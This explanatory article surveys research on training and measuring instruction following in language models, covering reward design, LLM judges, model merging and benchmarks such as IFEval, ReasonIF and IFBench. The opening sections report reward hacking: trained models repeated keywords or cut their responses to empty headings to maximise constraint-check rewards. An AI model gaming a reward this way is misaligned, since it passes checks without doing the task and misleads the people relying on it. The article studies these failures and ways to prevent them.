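If a reward checks only the constraints, a model can earn it without doing the task. In the extreme case, the flower-shop response repeated the required keywords in bold instead of working out a discount. A milder but more general harm is the drop in the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. Its GSM8K score fell by only about a point, so the training harmed the quality of its writing much more than its arithmetic.

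*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) reports another kind of reward hacking in Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain. By step 180, the model was getting the maximum reward, but its median response to other prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and some training responses consisted of empty headings or one repeated phrase. Cutting content can be an easy way to raise the reward because a short response has fewer places to break a rule. The flower-shop prompt required at least 972 words, so the model couldn't do this and filled the space with keywords instead.

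Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a reward model that scores overall quality. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose one water notice is a string of keywords that passes all four checks, and another is well written but fails one check because it is seven words too long. With weights of 1, the first gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the second gets 3 + 1 = 4. Without the reward model, the string of keywords would have scored higher, 4 to 3.

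After 1,100 steps with this reward, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, avoiding 10.3 of the 12.2 points it would otherwise have lost. But it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval, where it scored 86.1, and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench, where it scored 30. A typical run lasted 2,000 steps, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

### Adding a judge to the reward

A general quality score doesn't show which part of a request a model missed. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge the remaining instructions, which are semantic. Each gives a 1 if the response meets all the constraints it checks and a 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two. If the water notice were cut to 70 words but a beginner in English couldn't follow it, it would get 1 from the code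 and 0 from the judge, so its reward would be 0.5.

The training set has about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of those constraints are semantic. The researchers had a model identify constraints that existing responses already met, such as a particular style, and then added those constraints to the original requests. This avoids most impossible combinations, because at least one response already meets the added constraints.

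They started from a version of Tülu 3 that had been fine-tuned but not yet preference-trained, and repeated the experiment with different checks. CFBench, one of the tests they used, covers a wide range of constraints.

| Checks used in the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
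| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for semantic instructions only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

The fourth row is some of the best evidence for a general skill. The reward did not depend on length, format or keywords, yet the model's score rose by almost eight points on IFEval, which tests only verifiable constraints. Training with code alone raised it by about six. Training with code alone did not help in the other direction and lowered the model's CFBench score by four points. The comparison somewhat favors the judge because most of the constraints in the training set were semantic.

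The choice of judge also mattered. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't write a reasoning trace, lowered the trained model's IFEval score by 7.6 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking several semantic instructions in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning. That reasoning takes a lot of compute, and waiting for the judge took up about 80% of each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate QwQ-32B needed one GPU instead of eight, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

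The method did little harm to reasoning. It raised the IFEval score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 59.9 to 75.6 and its GSM8K score from 87.0 to 90.0, but lowered its score on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, from 35.0 to 33.6. The Tülu model improved on both mathematics tests.

Its AlpacaEval score also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell from 33.5 to 21.3. That model started higher because it had already been through preference training. Peng and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that a judge in the reward would have kept such a high score from falling.

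The models may already have had much of the ability that this training brought out. Before training, Peng and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one fully correct response was more than 20 percentage points higher than the share answered correctly in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning can raise a score simply by making correct responses more common.

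He and colleagues, who built AdvancedIF, used rubrics as rewards. One trained model writes yes/no criteria for a request, and another, fine-tuned to grade, checks the response against them. The model being trained gets credit for each kind of requirement a person might write down, including doing the task itself. Goldstein and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other instruction-following tests, but note that the method relies on rubrics written by experts, so it is costly to extend to new subjects.

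### Constraints tied to parts of a document

To avoid relying on experts, Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs generate both the tasks and the criteria. Each task in LIFT gives the model a topic and usually an outline, and attaches constraints to individual sections. One asks for a document about the ice hockey world championships in which the section on history must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. Code checks the first two, and an LLM judge checks the third after reading only that section. The reward is

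reward = 0.1 × share of outline checks passed + 0.9 × share of other constraints met

Goldstein and colleagues' formula gives verifiable constraints and content requirements equal weight, and the tasks include similar numbers of each. A document that passed every program's check but failed every content requirement could therefore score about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, although Goldstein and colleagues say that a response with the right formatting and no meaningful content would score close to zero. A document that did both would still score much higher, so training still encourages the model to write real content.

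The responses didn't shrink as they had with IFTrain. They also didn't shrink with a version that had no outlines and whose prompts look much like IFEval's. This suggests that the content requirements made the difference, though the comparison isn't perfect because the topics still differed from IFTrain's.

The scores after 180 steps show how far each kind of training carried over:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT |
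|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each model improved most on the test that most resembled its training. The IFTrain model also gained five points on IFEval, which has similar constraints, and about three on LIFT's test, but the LIFT model barely improved on any test except its own. Goldstein and colleagues emphasize that LIFT raised the last two scores while IFTrain lowered them, but all four changes are smaller than two points. On AdvancedIF, even the gap between the two trained models is within the margin of error for separate sets of prompts. The clearer result is that the LIFT model gained 40 points at drafting documents but only about one point on IFEval, which supports the narrow-skill view more directly than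 anything in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments. None of the five tests covers mathematics.

Some of the 40-point gain may also come from the model learning what the judge accepts, because the same judge, Gemma 4 31B, provided the training reward and graded the test. In a check against human graders, the judge passed 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected.

A larger model did transfer some of what it learned between formats. Qwen3-32B scored 60.4 on LIFT's prompts without outlines. Training only on prompts with outlines raised its score to 80.5, while training on a mixture of prompts with and without outlines raised it to 89.6. But both kinds of prompt come from the same generator and use the same types of constraint.

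### Rewarding the reasoning

Two groups that hold the planning view have tried to teach models to reason about requests, on the theory that good reasoning will carry over to constraints of any kind. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues give a response +2 if it meets every constraint, −2 if it meets none, and partial credit in between. The response also gains a point if its reasoning and answer are in the right format and loses one if they aren't. The score includes only constraints that apply to the case. If a request calls for a letter when the water is off for more than three hours and a text message otherwise, a response to a four-hour outage isn't graded on the rules for text messages.

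The training method filters out requests where reasoning does harm. It also trains the model to imitate responses from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to keep its writing fluent as it learns to satisfy the checks.

The method helped small models most. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average over seven tests rose from 50.6 to 62.4, although ordinary fine-tuning on good responses raised it to 59.7. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose only from 72.6 to 73.4. On IFBench, which shares no prompts with the training data, the average of the four scores rose by 1.3 to 6.3 points across six models.

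Their most surprising result came from changing the mix of training data. All of these scores are for Qwen2.5-7B when it reasons before answering:

| Training data | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3 |
| Mathematics only | 72.1 |
| Instructions only | 64.8 |
| One part mathematics to five parts instructions | 70.9 |
| Equal parts | 73.4 |
| Five parts mathematics to one part instructions | 73.2 |

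Training on instructions alone made the model worse, but adding mathematics made it better than it was before training. More mathematics went with longer reasoning and better scores, which would strongly support the planning view if other teams reproduced it. But more than half of the gain from mathematics alone came from a single test, FB-Bench, which measures how models respond to feedback. Its scores ranged from about 43 to 64 between versions of the experiment. Peng and colleagues also got large gains without any mathematics in their training set, so mathematics isn't always necessary.

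Yang and colleagues go further and reward the reasoning itself. In *ImpRIF*, the total reward has three parts:

- the share of constraints and rubric items that the response meets
- a bonus equal to the amount, if any, by which it beats a stronger model's response
- up to 0.2 for the reasoning trace, which a judge compares with the reference graph and scores for logic and correctness

Suppose a response meets three of four constraints and the stronger model's response meets two. The first part is 0.75 and the bonus is 0.25. If the judge gives the trace 0.8 for logic and 0.6 for correctness, the third part is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the total is 1.14.

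These are the results for Qwen3-32B at each stage. SysBench tests whether models follow instructions in the system prompt.

| Training | SysBench | MultiChallenge | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 44.2 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces that follow the graph | 83.6 | 55.1 | 84.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning, first part only | 84.4 | 55.0 | 85.5 |
| First part and reward for the trace | 85.9 | 53.7 | 85.6 |
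| All three parts | 86.0 | 57.8 | 85.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Adding the reward for the trace raised one score by 1.6 points, lowered another by 1.4 and left the third almost unchanged, so there is little sign that this reward by itself helped this model. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning slightly lowered the MultiChallenge score, to 43.4. The model seems to have needed examples of good reasoning before rewards could improve it.

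These gains are more persuasive than gains on a test built from the training constraints, because outside teams wrote all three tests. Mathematics scores also didn't fall as instruction following improved. The score on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, rose from 79.2 to 81.0, and the score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0 to 73.3, a difference of one problem out of 30.

### Merging two models

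If reasoning and instruction following must compete, then a model that gains one ability should lose some of the other, however it gains it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, tested this without further training, by combining the weights of two existing models. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its instruction-tuned version, adjusted the difference, and added it to a reasoning model:

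merged model = reasoning model + λ × (scaled and adjusted difference)

The number λ sets how much of the difference to add. The adjustment has two stages. The first uses 150 examples of reasoning to remove anything in the difference that would change how the model handles the markers around its reasoning. The second scales the difference for each part of the model according to how strongly that part attends to the instructions when the model writes the words they govern.

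Without the first stage, a merge can break the format. When the researchers added the difference without that stage, the model failed to mark the end of its reasoning in 6.4% of its IFEval responses, which can make a checker count the reasoning as part of the answer. With the first stage, this never happened. Some of the apparent competition between the two abilities may therefore be a formatting failure.

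They merged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 70.4 | 55.5 | 63.2 |
| ComplexBench | 43.6 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Average of six mathematics tests | 47.3 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| MathIF: all constraints met | 48.8 | 25.9 | 35.1 |
| MathIF: problem solved | 41.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| MathIF: both | 19.8 | 12.6 | 20.5 |

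The merged model followed instructions better than the reasoning model and was no worse at mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with an inherent trade-off between the two. The IFEval gain is less informative than the others because the researchers used responses to IFEval prompts to choose the scaling. They did not use MathIF for that choice, and the share of MathIF prompts on which the model both followed the instructions and solved the problem rose by 7.9 points, more than the margin of error.

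The MathIF scores also show no sign that meeting the constraints and solving the problem compete within a single response. If the two were independent, the merged model would do both on 19.2% of prompts (0.351 × 0.548). It did both on 20.5%. The other two models are also within about a percentage point of their predicted rates.

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training and instruction tuning change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, which they take as a sign that the two interfere little. This is weak evidence on its own, because two arbitrary changes to millions of weights would usually look unrelated too. The merged model also recovered only about half of the reasoning model's IFEval deficit, so it still scores well below the instruction-tuned model.

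They suggest that better instruction following raised the mathematics scores by improving the models' reasoning. Their results for the 32-billion-parameter models don't fit that explanation well. Merging raised the mathematics average from 68.0 to 75.7, but it raised the IFEval score only from 76.5 to 77.3. The instruction-tuned model's weights may have helped with mathematics in another way, such as by making the merged model present its final answers more consistently.

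## Do models obey instructions about how they reason?

Most open reasoning models fail to follow most instructions about their reasoning traces, even when they follow the same instructions in their answers. The building manager's constraints apply only to the notice, but the manager could also write, "Reason in Spanish so that I can check your thinking, and write the notice in English." A model that reasoned in English would break the instruction about the trace, even if it wrote a perfect English notice.

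Users have practical reasons to control the reasoning trace. Someone who pays by the token may want it short, and a developer may want it in JSON so that a program can inspect it. Others may want the model to take certain steps in order, such as checking its answer before giving it.

Privacy is another reason. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, point out that traces often repeat passwords or personal details, which an attacker may be able to extract even if the interface hides the trace. In one of their tests, the model has to keep such information out of its trace. On their privacy measure, where 100% means no leaks, Qwen3-14B's answers scored 99.9% and its traces 11.8%.

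### ReasonIF

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, which was asked to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words when reasoning. The trace began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words," and kept going. The answer, "15", was correct and short, but the quoted opening of the trace was already over the limit.

Their test has 300 questions, which range from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each comes with one of six constraints on the trace:

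- use a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a set disclaimer
- use JSON
- use only capital letters
- use no commas

The researchers also ran the same questions with the constraint applied to the answer instead of the reasoning trace, and asked the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. Six open models, with 14 to 671 billion parameters, met the constraint in an average of 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of traces. The best, a thinking version of Qwen3-235B, met it in 78.7% of answers and about 25% of traces. The researchers left out closed models such as Claude because their developers didn't provide the traces.

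A model might have taken "format your reasoning" to mean the explanation in its answer, not its reasoning trace. To check, the researchers gave three models a prompt that named the markers around the trace, but this change made no significant difference.

Some of the successes may also be accidental. Of the 52 prompts that specify a language, 14 specify English, so a model that always reasoned in English would pass 27% of them, roughly what the weakest model scored. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, used the right language every time. No model produced a trace in JSON or all capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its answers.

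Compliance also tended to be lower on harder questions. For each of six models, Kwon and colleagues compared accuracy and trace compliance across the five sources of questions, and the correlations averaged 0.78. With only five points per model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and only two of the six do. Longer traces may explain part of the pattern. Adjusting for trace length reduced Qwen3-235B's correlation from 0.86 to 0.34, though all six correlations stayed positive.

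The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they told a model that its trace had broken the instruction, showed it the previous attempt and asked again. This raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, but it stayed below 45% for every model. The gain was largest for word limits, partly because models often wrote less on the second attempt anyway.

The second remedy was to fine-tune GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of its own traces, rewritten to follow the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. After training on another 715 examples, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%.

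### Newer models

Newer models vary widely in how well they follow instructions about their reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested eight constraints on the reasoning trace, such as writing in Spanish, numbering every sentence and avoiding a particular word. GLM-5.2 scored 50%, Qwen3-32B about 8% and Olmo 3.1 32B Think about 3%, even though Olmo follows constraints on its answers very well. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with ReasonIF's.

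Most failures began with the first word of the trace. Qwen3-32B and Olmo started almost every trace with "Okay", which breaks rules such as using only capitals. The instruction made a correct opening more likely, but it was still very unlikely. When a trace started in the required form, the models often continued in it, so their habitual opening seems to be much of the problem.

But following instructions about the trace may not be a single skill. Across 12 models, those better at adding something to the trace or changing its style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. Only two of the eight constraints involved leaving something out, so this pattern is tentative.

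### Training on small corrections

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training methods are poorly suited to this problem. Fine-tuning on a complete trace teaches a model to copy every word, including choices that have nothing to do with the instruction. If a stronger model wrote the trace, copying it can also disrupt how the smaller model normally solves problems.

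Reinforcement learning avoids copying, but it usually gives one reward to the whole response. A trace with one forbidden comma gets the same reward of zero as a trace with a hundred, and the reward doesn't show where the mistake was.

Their method corrects the model's own traces instead:

1. The model writes a response.
2. An editor finds the first place where the response breaks the instruction and changes as little as possible. The editor is a program for simple rules and GPT-5 for harder ones.
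3. The model continues from the correction. The editor steps in again if necessary, up to ten times.
4. Training makes the corrected tokens more probable. A penalty discourages changes to how the model writes the rest.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log P(corrected tokens, given the request and the text before the mistake)

Suppose the user wants the reasoning in Chinese and the answer in English, but the model starts reasoning in English. The editor replaces the opening with Chinese and repeats this until the model continues in Chinese. If the model then answers in Chinese too, the editor switches the answer back to English. A Chinese opening with a probability of 0.1% gives a loss of 6.9, and raising its probability to 50% cuts the loss to 0.7. Corrections average less than two tokens.

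The researchers compared several ways of training Qwen3-32B. The last column gives accuracy on olympiad problems with no instruction about the trace.

| Training | ReasonIF | Three unfamiliar constraints | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Full traces, the model's own with corrections | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Full traces from GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO, one reward per response | 64% | 30% | 60% |
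| Corrections only, prepared in advance | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, updated during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same corrected traces, but training only on the corrections raised compliance from 40% to 87%, which supports the argument against copying whole traces. The model never learned to use JSON with GRPO, as expected if no attempt earned a reward. The method also raised the ReasonIF score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a 2026 model, from 8% to 96%.

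The 97% is for the same six kinds of constraint the model was trained on. On three unfamiliar kinds, which required labeled sections or tags, the model with the best ReasonIF score reached only 34%. The mathematics scores also don't measure how well the models solve problems while obeying an instruction about the reasoning trace. Solving them could be much harder under a tight word limit.

The researchers then tested whether following instructions about reasoning leads to better answers. They trained Qwen3-32B to draft a response in its reasoning trace, check it against the constraints and revise it if necessary. The trained model followed this procedure in 92% of IFEval responses. On prompts with a single constraint, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% for constraint types used in training but fell from 93% to 91% for other types.

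The review was the weak point. A model can follow an instruction to check its work and still check it badly. Of 631 drafts that broke a constraint, the model detected the problem and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it fixed about 70 drafts.

### Putting a reminder in the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that needs no training. GPT-4o reads the request and writes a short reminder, such as "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." A program changes the reminder to "I should ensure…" and places it at the start of the reasoning trace, and the reasoning model continues from there. The method requires access to the trace, so it is mainly practical with open models.

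The researchers also tried adding the reminder to the prompt instead. These are strict prompt-level scores on IFEval:

| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the trace | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
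| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 82.4% |

A reminder in the trace raised scores by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 3.9 for one in the prompt, so most of the benefit seems to come from restating the constraints in either place. The researchers suggest that the trace works better because models attend more to their own reasoning than to the prompt. This fits what Li and colleagues found, but the researchers' attention maps come from a safety test, and the difference to be explained is only about one point.

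IFEval also can't show whether the reminder makes problems harder for models to solve. A similar reminder did so when Fu and colleagues tried it on MathIF.

The same method can change the trace itself. Inserting a line about solving the problem "without thinking too much" shortened R1-Qwen-32B's traces on mathematics problems by 23%, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.0%. Putting a similar request in the prompt shortened them by 12%. For QwQ-32B, the prompt request worked better, shortening traces by 12%, compared with 4% for the inserted line.

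### Does a disobedient trace predict a disobedient answer?

A model's score for following instructions in its trace is a poor guide to how well it follows them in its answers. Puerto and colleagues scored the two separately on IFEval, then fine-tuned each model and selected the version with the most compliant traces. These are loose constraint-level scores:

| Model | Trace, before | Answer, before | Trace, after | Answer, after |
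|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% | 70.3% | 56.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 84.7% | 65.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 87.0% | 76.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.2% | 89.9% | 68.4% | 54.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the largest model's answers scored almost 20 points higher than the smallest's, but its reasoning traces scored only about four points higher. The traces probably met some of the constraints by accident.

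Fine-tuning made the traces more compliant and the answers much less so. The researchers suspect overfitting, since the versions with the most compliant traces had trained on only about 1,000 examples, all with instructions about the trace. Using separate added weights for the trace and the answer largely avoided the conflict, and Qwen3-8B then scored 76.3% on traces and 86.2% on answers. But this version solved only 22.9% of the MathIF problems, down from 41.0%, a drop that may be specific to this small training set.

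The most likely reason models disobey instructions about their reasoning traces is that developers rarely reward a trace's form. Kwon and colleagues suggest this, and their results for DeepSeek-R1 fit it well. DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its traces in one language, and the model followed every instruction about language but none about JSON or capitals. The large gains from small corrections also suggest that models can learn to control their traces when they are trained to.

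Rewarding only the answer doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on either mathematics or constraints on the answer. Training on mathematics alone raised the models' average IFEval accuracy by 6.5 and 7.9 points. But on MathIF and ReasonIF, gains in mathematics or instruction following translated only partly into responses that were both correct and compliant.

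What a trace contains can change the answer a great deal, even if breaking a rule about commas or capitals in the trace does no harm. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that three models included an expected item in over 99% of their answers. When the researchers inserted hints into the trace that steered away from that item, the rate fell below 15% for the Qwen models. But Senthil Kumar found that a trace helps little if it merely relates to a constraint.

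Comparing average scores also can't show whether the two failures occur in the same responses. Kwon and colleagues tested traces and answers in separate runs, so a model might break a rule in the trace on the same questions where its answer would break it. Researchers could check this by applying the same constraint to the trace and the answer in each response, then counting how often the answer fails when the trace complies and when it doesn't.

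## What instruction-following scores measure that reasoning scores do not

A reasoning score shows how often a model reaches the right answer. An instruction-following score shows how often its response meets the conditions in the request, and it may leave out whether the content is right. Suppose the building manager asks:

> The building has 24 apartments, and each needs two liters of drinking water for every hour the supply is off. The water will be off from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. How many liters should I store? Reply in one sentence of no more than 12 words and don't use commas.

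The water is off for four hours, so the answer is 24 × 2 × 4 = 192. Here is how three responses would do on a math test and on a test like IFEval:

| Response | Math test | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|
| "Each apartment needs 8 liters, because the water is off for 4 hours. For 24 apartments, that makes 192 liters." | Pass | Fail |
| "You should store 96 liters of drinking water." | Fail | Pass |
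| "You should store 192 liters of drinking water." | Pass | Pass |

The first response is correct but breaks all three constraints. The second meets all three but leaves out the two liters per hour, so the building would run short. The instruction test checks only the constraints, so a reply of "Hello." would also pass.

Graders of reasoning tests often deliberately overlook failures to follow format instructions. On multiple-choice tests, Artificial Analysis tells models to end with a line such as "Answer: A". If a response lacks that line, the grading program tries looser patterns in turn, such as "answer is B" or a single letter at the end. For AIME 2025, which the company has since retired, a model checked answers that the program couldn't match. Under its instructions, "64 square feet" counted as equal to "64".

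This tolerance makes sense in a test of reasoning, because a model that answers correctly shouldn't lose marks for its layout. But it also hides formatting failures that matter elsewhere, since an application that expects "Answer: A" might not be able to read the same answer in another format.

### Do the two kinds of score rank models differently?

In May 2026, Ai2 published IFBench results alongside scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of several abilities:

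| Model | IFBench | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | between 54.3% and 58.6% | 57 |

Three of these models tied on the Index, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on IFBench. The margin of error on each IFBench score is five or six points, so chance can't explain that gap. IFBench counted towards the Index at the time, so Claude must have done better than Gemini on the rest of the Index to tie.

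The Index covers knowledge and tool use as well as reasoning, so this doesn't directly compare instruction following with reasoning. On MathIF, models that solved more math problems also tended to meet more constraints. The two results are compatible. MathIF's models ranged from very small to fairly large, and larger or better-trained models may do better at most things. Leading models are closer in general ability, so differences in what their developers trained for may show up more clearly.

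Ai2 said in its post that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Index "due to saturation", saying it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. That is hard to reconcile with the May results, in which well-known models scored from 54% to 83%. Newer models may have scored closer together, but the announcement doesn't give the scores behind the decision. The same update shifted the Index towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools to complete a task in many steps.

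The Index still does not include IFBench. Its current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026 and combines nine other tests. Artificial Analysis runs IFBench separately, with 294 questions and five attempts at each.

Changes to the Index can alter how unchanged models compare. Between May and June, GPT-5.5's Index score fell from 60 to 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 57 to 46. Removing IFBench would tend to hurt Gemini, which did well on it. But Artificial Analysis also upgraded three other tests and changed the weights, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the fall came from removing IFBench.

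Grok 4.3 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Chance could easily account for the 0.4-point gap. MiniMax-M3 scored only 44 on the Index in June, when Claude Fable 5 led with 60.

The top IFBench score has barely moved since May, when Grok 4.20 led with the same 82.9%. The remaining failures could come from hard constraints or from faulty prompts like those in IFEval, and auditing the prompts would help separate the two. The newest models may also be missing from the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives that model an Index score of 57 and covers about 20 individual tests, but not IFBench.

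### When the request changes slightly

A user who gets a good response to one request might expect an equally good response to a similar one. IFEval++, the test made up of IFEval's prompts and the variants that Dong and colleagues wrote, shows which changes do the most harm. Each prompt has three variants of each kind, and each of the middle columns below gives the share of prompts on which a model passed the original and all three:

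| Model | Original only | Reworded | Condition added | Setting or task changed | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Rewording does little harm to the stronger models. Llama scored slightly lower when it had to pass ten runs of the same wording, so ordinary variation between runs could account for much of the drop.

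Adding a condition lowers scores more, even though a response can ignore the new condition and still pass. A manager who adds "and keep the paragraphs short" to a request for a notice may get one that breaks a word limit the model had met before. This fits Vasileva's results on adding constraints.

A model can start failing a prompt when its constraint is made easier. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with length constraints and varied the word count in each constraint from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many of the prompts, although any response that met the first limit would also meet the second.

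Measuring reliability can also change how models rank. Gemma 3 27B tied for 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts but came seventh when models had to pass all ten versions of each prompt. Llama 3.3 70B was the most reliable open model even though it isn't a reasoning model. More reasoning effort made GPT-5-mini more reliable but Qwen3-32B less reliable.

Generating several responses helped more consistently. Qwen3-4B beat Llama's single-attempt score when it could write three responses to each version and only one had to succeed. A developer can use this method only with a program that identifies a passing response. Asking the model can't replace that program, because when Dong and colleagues had two Qwen models rate their chances of following each prompt, the ratings separated successes from failures barely better than chance.

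The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Training on general instructions slightly lowered its reliability, while training on further variants of IFEval prompts steadily raised it. These results support the narrow-skill view, although the IFEval variants closely resembled the test.

None of this shows that instruction-following scores are more fragile than reasoning scores. To test that, researchers would have to make equally small changes to math problems and require a model to solve every version.

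### Constraints on part of the output

Most instruction tests apply each constraint to the whole response, but people who build software on language models often need to control individual parts of the response. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) examined 1,232 prompt templates from applications on GitHub, selecting only templates with at least one constraint on the output. On average, these constraints made up 46.4% of a template's text. About half of the templates called for a structured format, such as JSON, a list or labeled sections, and a third specified one format nested inside another.

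Mao and Chen then built a test of 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. One prompt asks for a news brief as a JSON object with a headline and three bullet points. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and each bullet can have at most 15 words. Their program finds the headline and checks its constraints only there, whereas a checker that searched the whole response for "policy" would accept the word even if it appeared only in a bullet. If the program can't find the headline, every constraint on the headline fails too.

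These are the prompt-level scores for four of the seven models they tested:

| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 15.5% |

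Every model's accuracy drops most at the first level of nesting. Later declines may come partly from the number of constraints, because a deeper structure has room for more of them. Between one level and three, GPT-5.5's prompt-level accuracy fell from 49.3% to 35.3%, but its constraint-level accuracy rose from 59.8% to 66.9%. We would expect this if the deeper prompts had more constraints and each one was no harder to meet.

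The models also rank differently here than on IFBench. In Ai2's figures, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0% on IFBench, ahead of GPT-5.5 and about 20 points ahead of the leading Claude models. Here it trails both GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Claude Opus. Mao and Chen set the thinking effort to high only for GPT-5.5 and Claude, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, a model's rank on one instruction-following test may not predict its rank on another.

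Mao and Chen say that GPT-5.5 and Claude held up better because they reasoned about the structure before answering. They found that both models usually worked through one branch of the structure before starting the next. But Mao and Chen didn't run either model with less thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 did badly even though it also reasons before it answers, so their results can't show how much the reasoning helped.

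Exact character counts were the hardest constraint, with a pass rate of 53.5% across all the models, compared with 67.3% for exact word counts. Mao and Chen suggest that models have had less practice with characters, since IFEval checks word counts but not the exact number of characters. Characters may also be harder to count because models process text as tokens, which usually contain several characters each.

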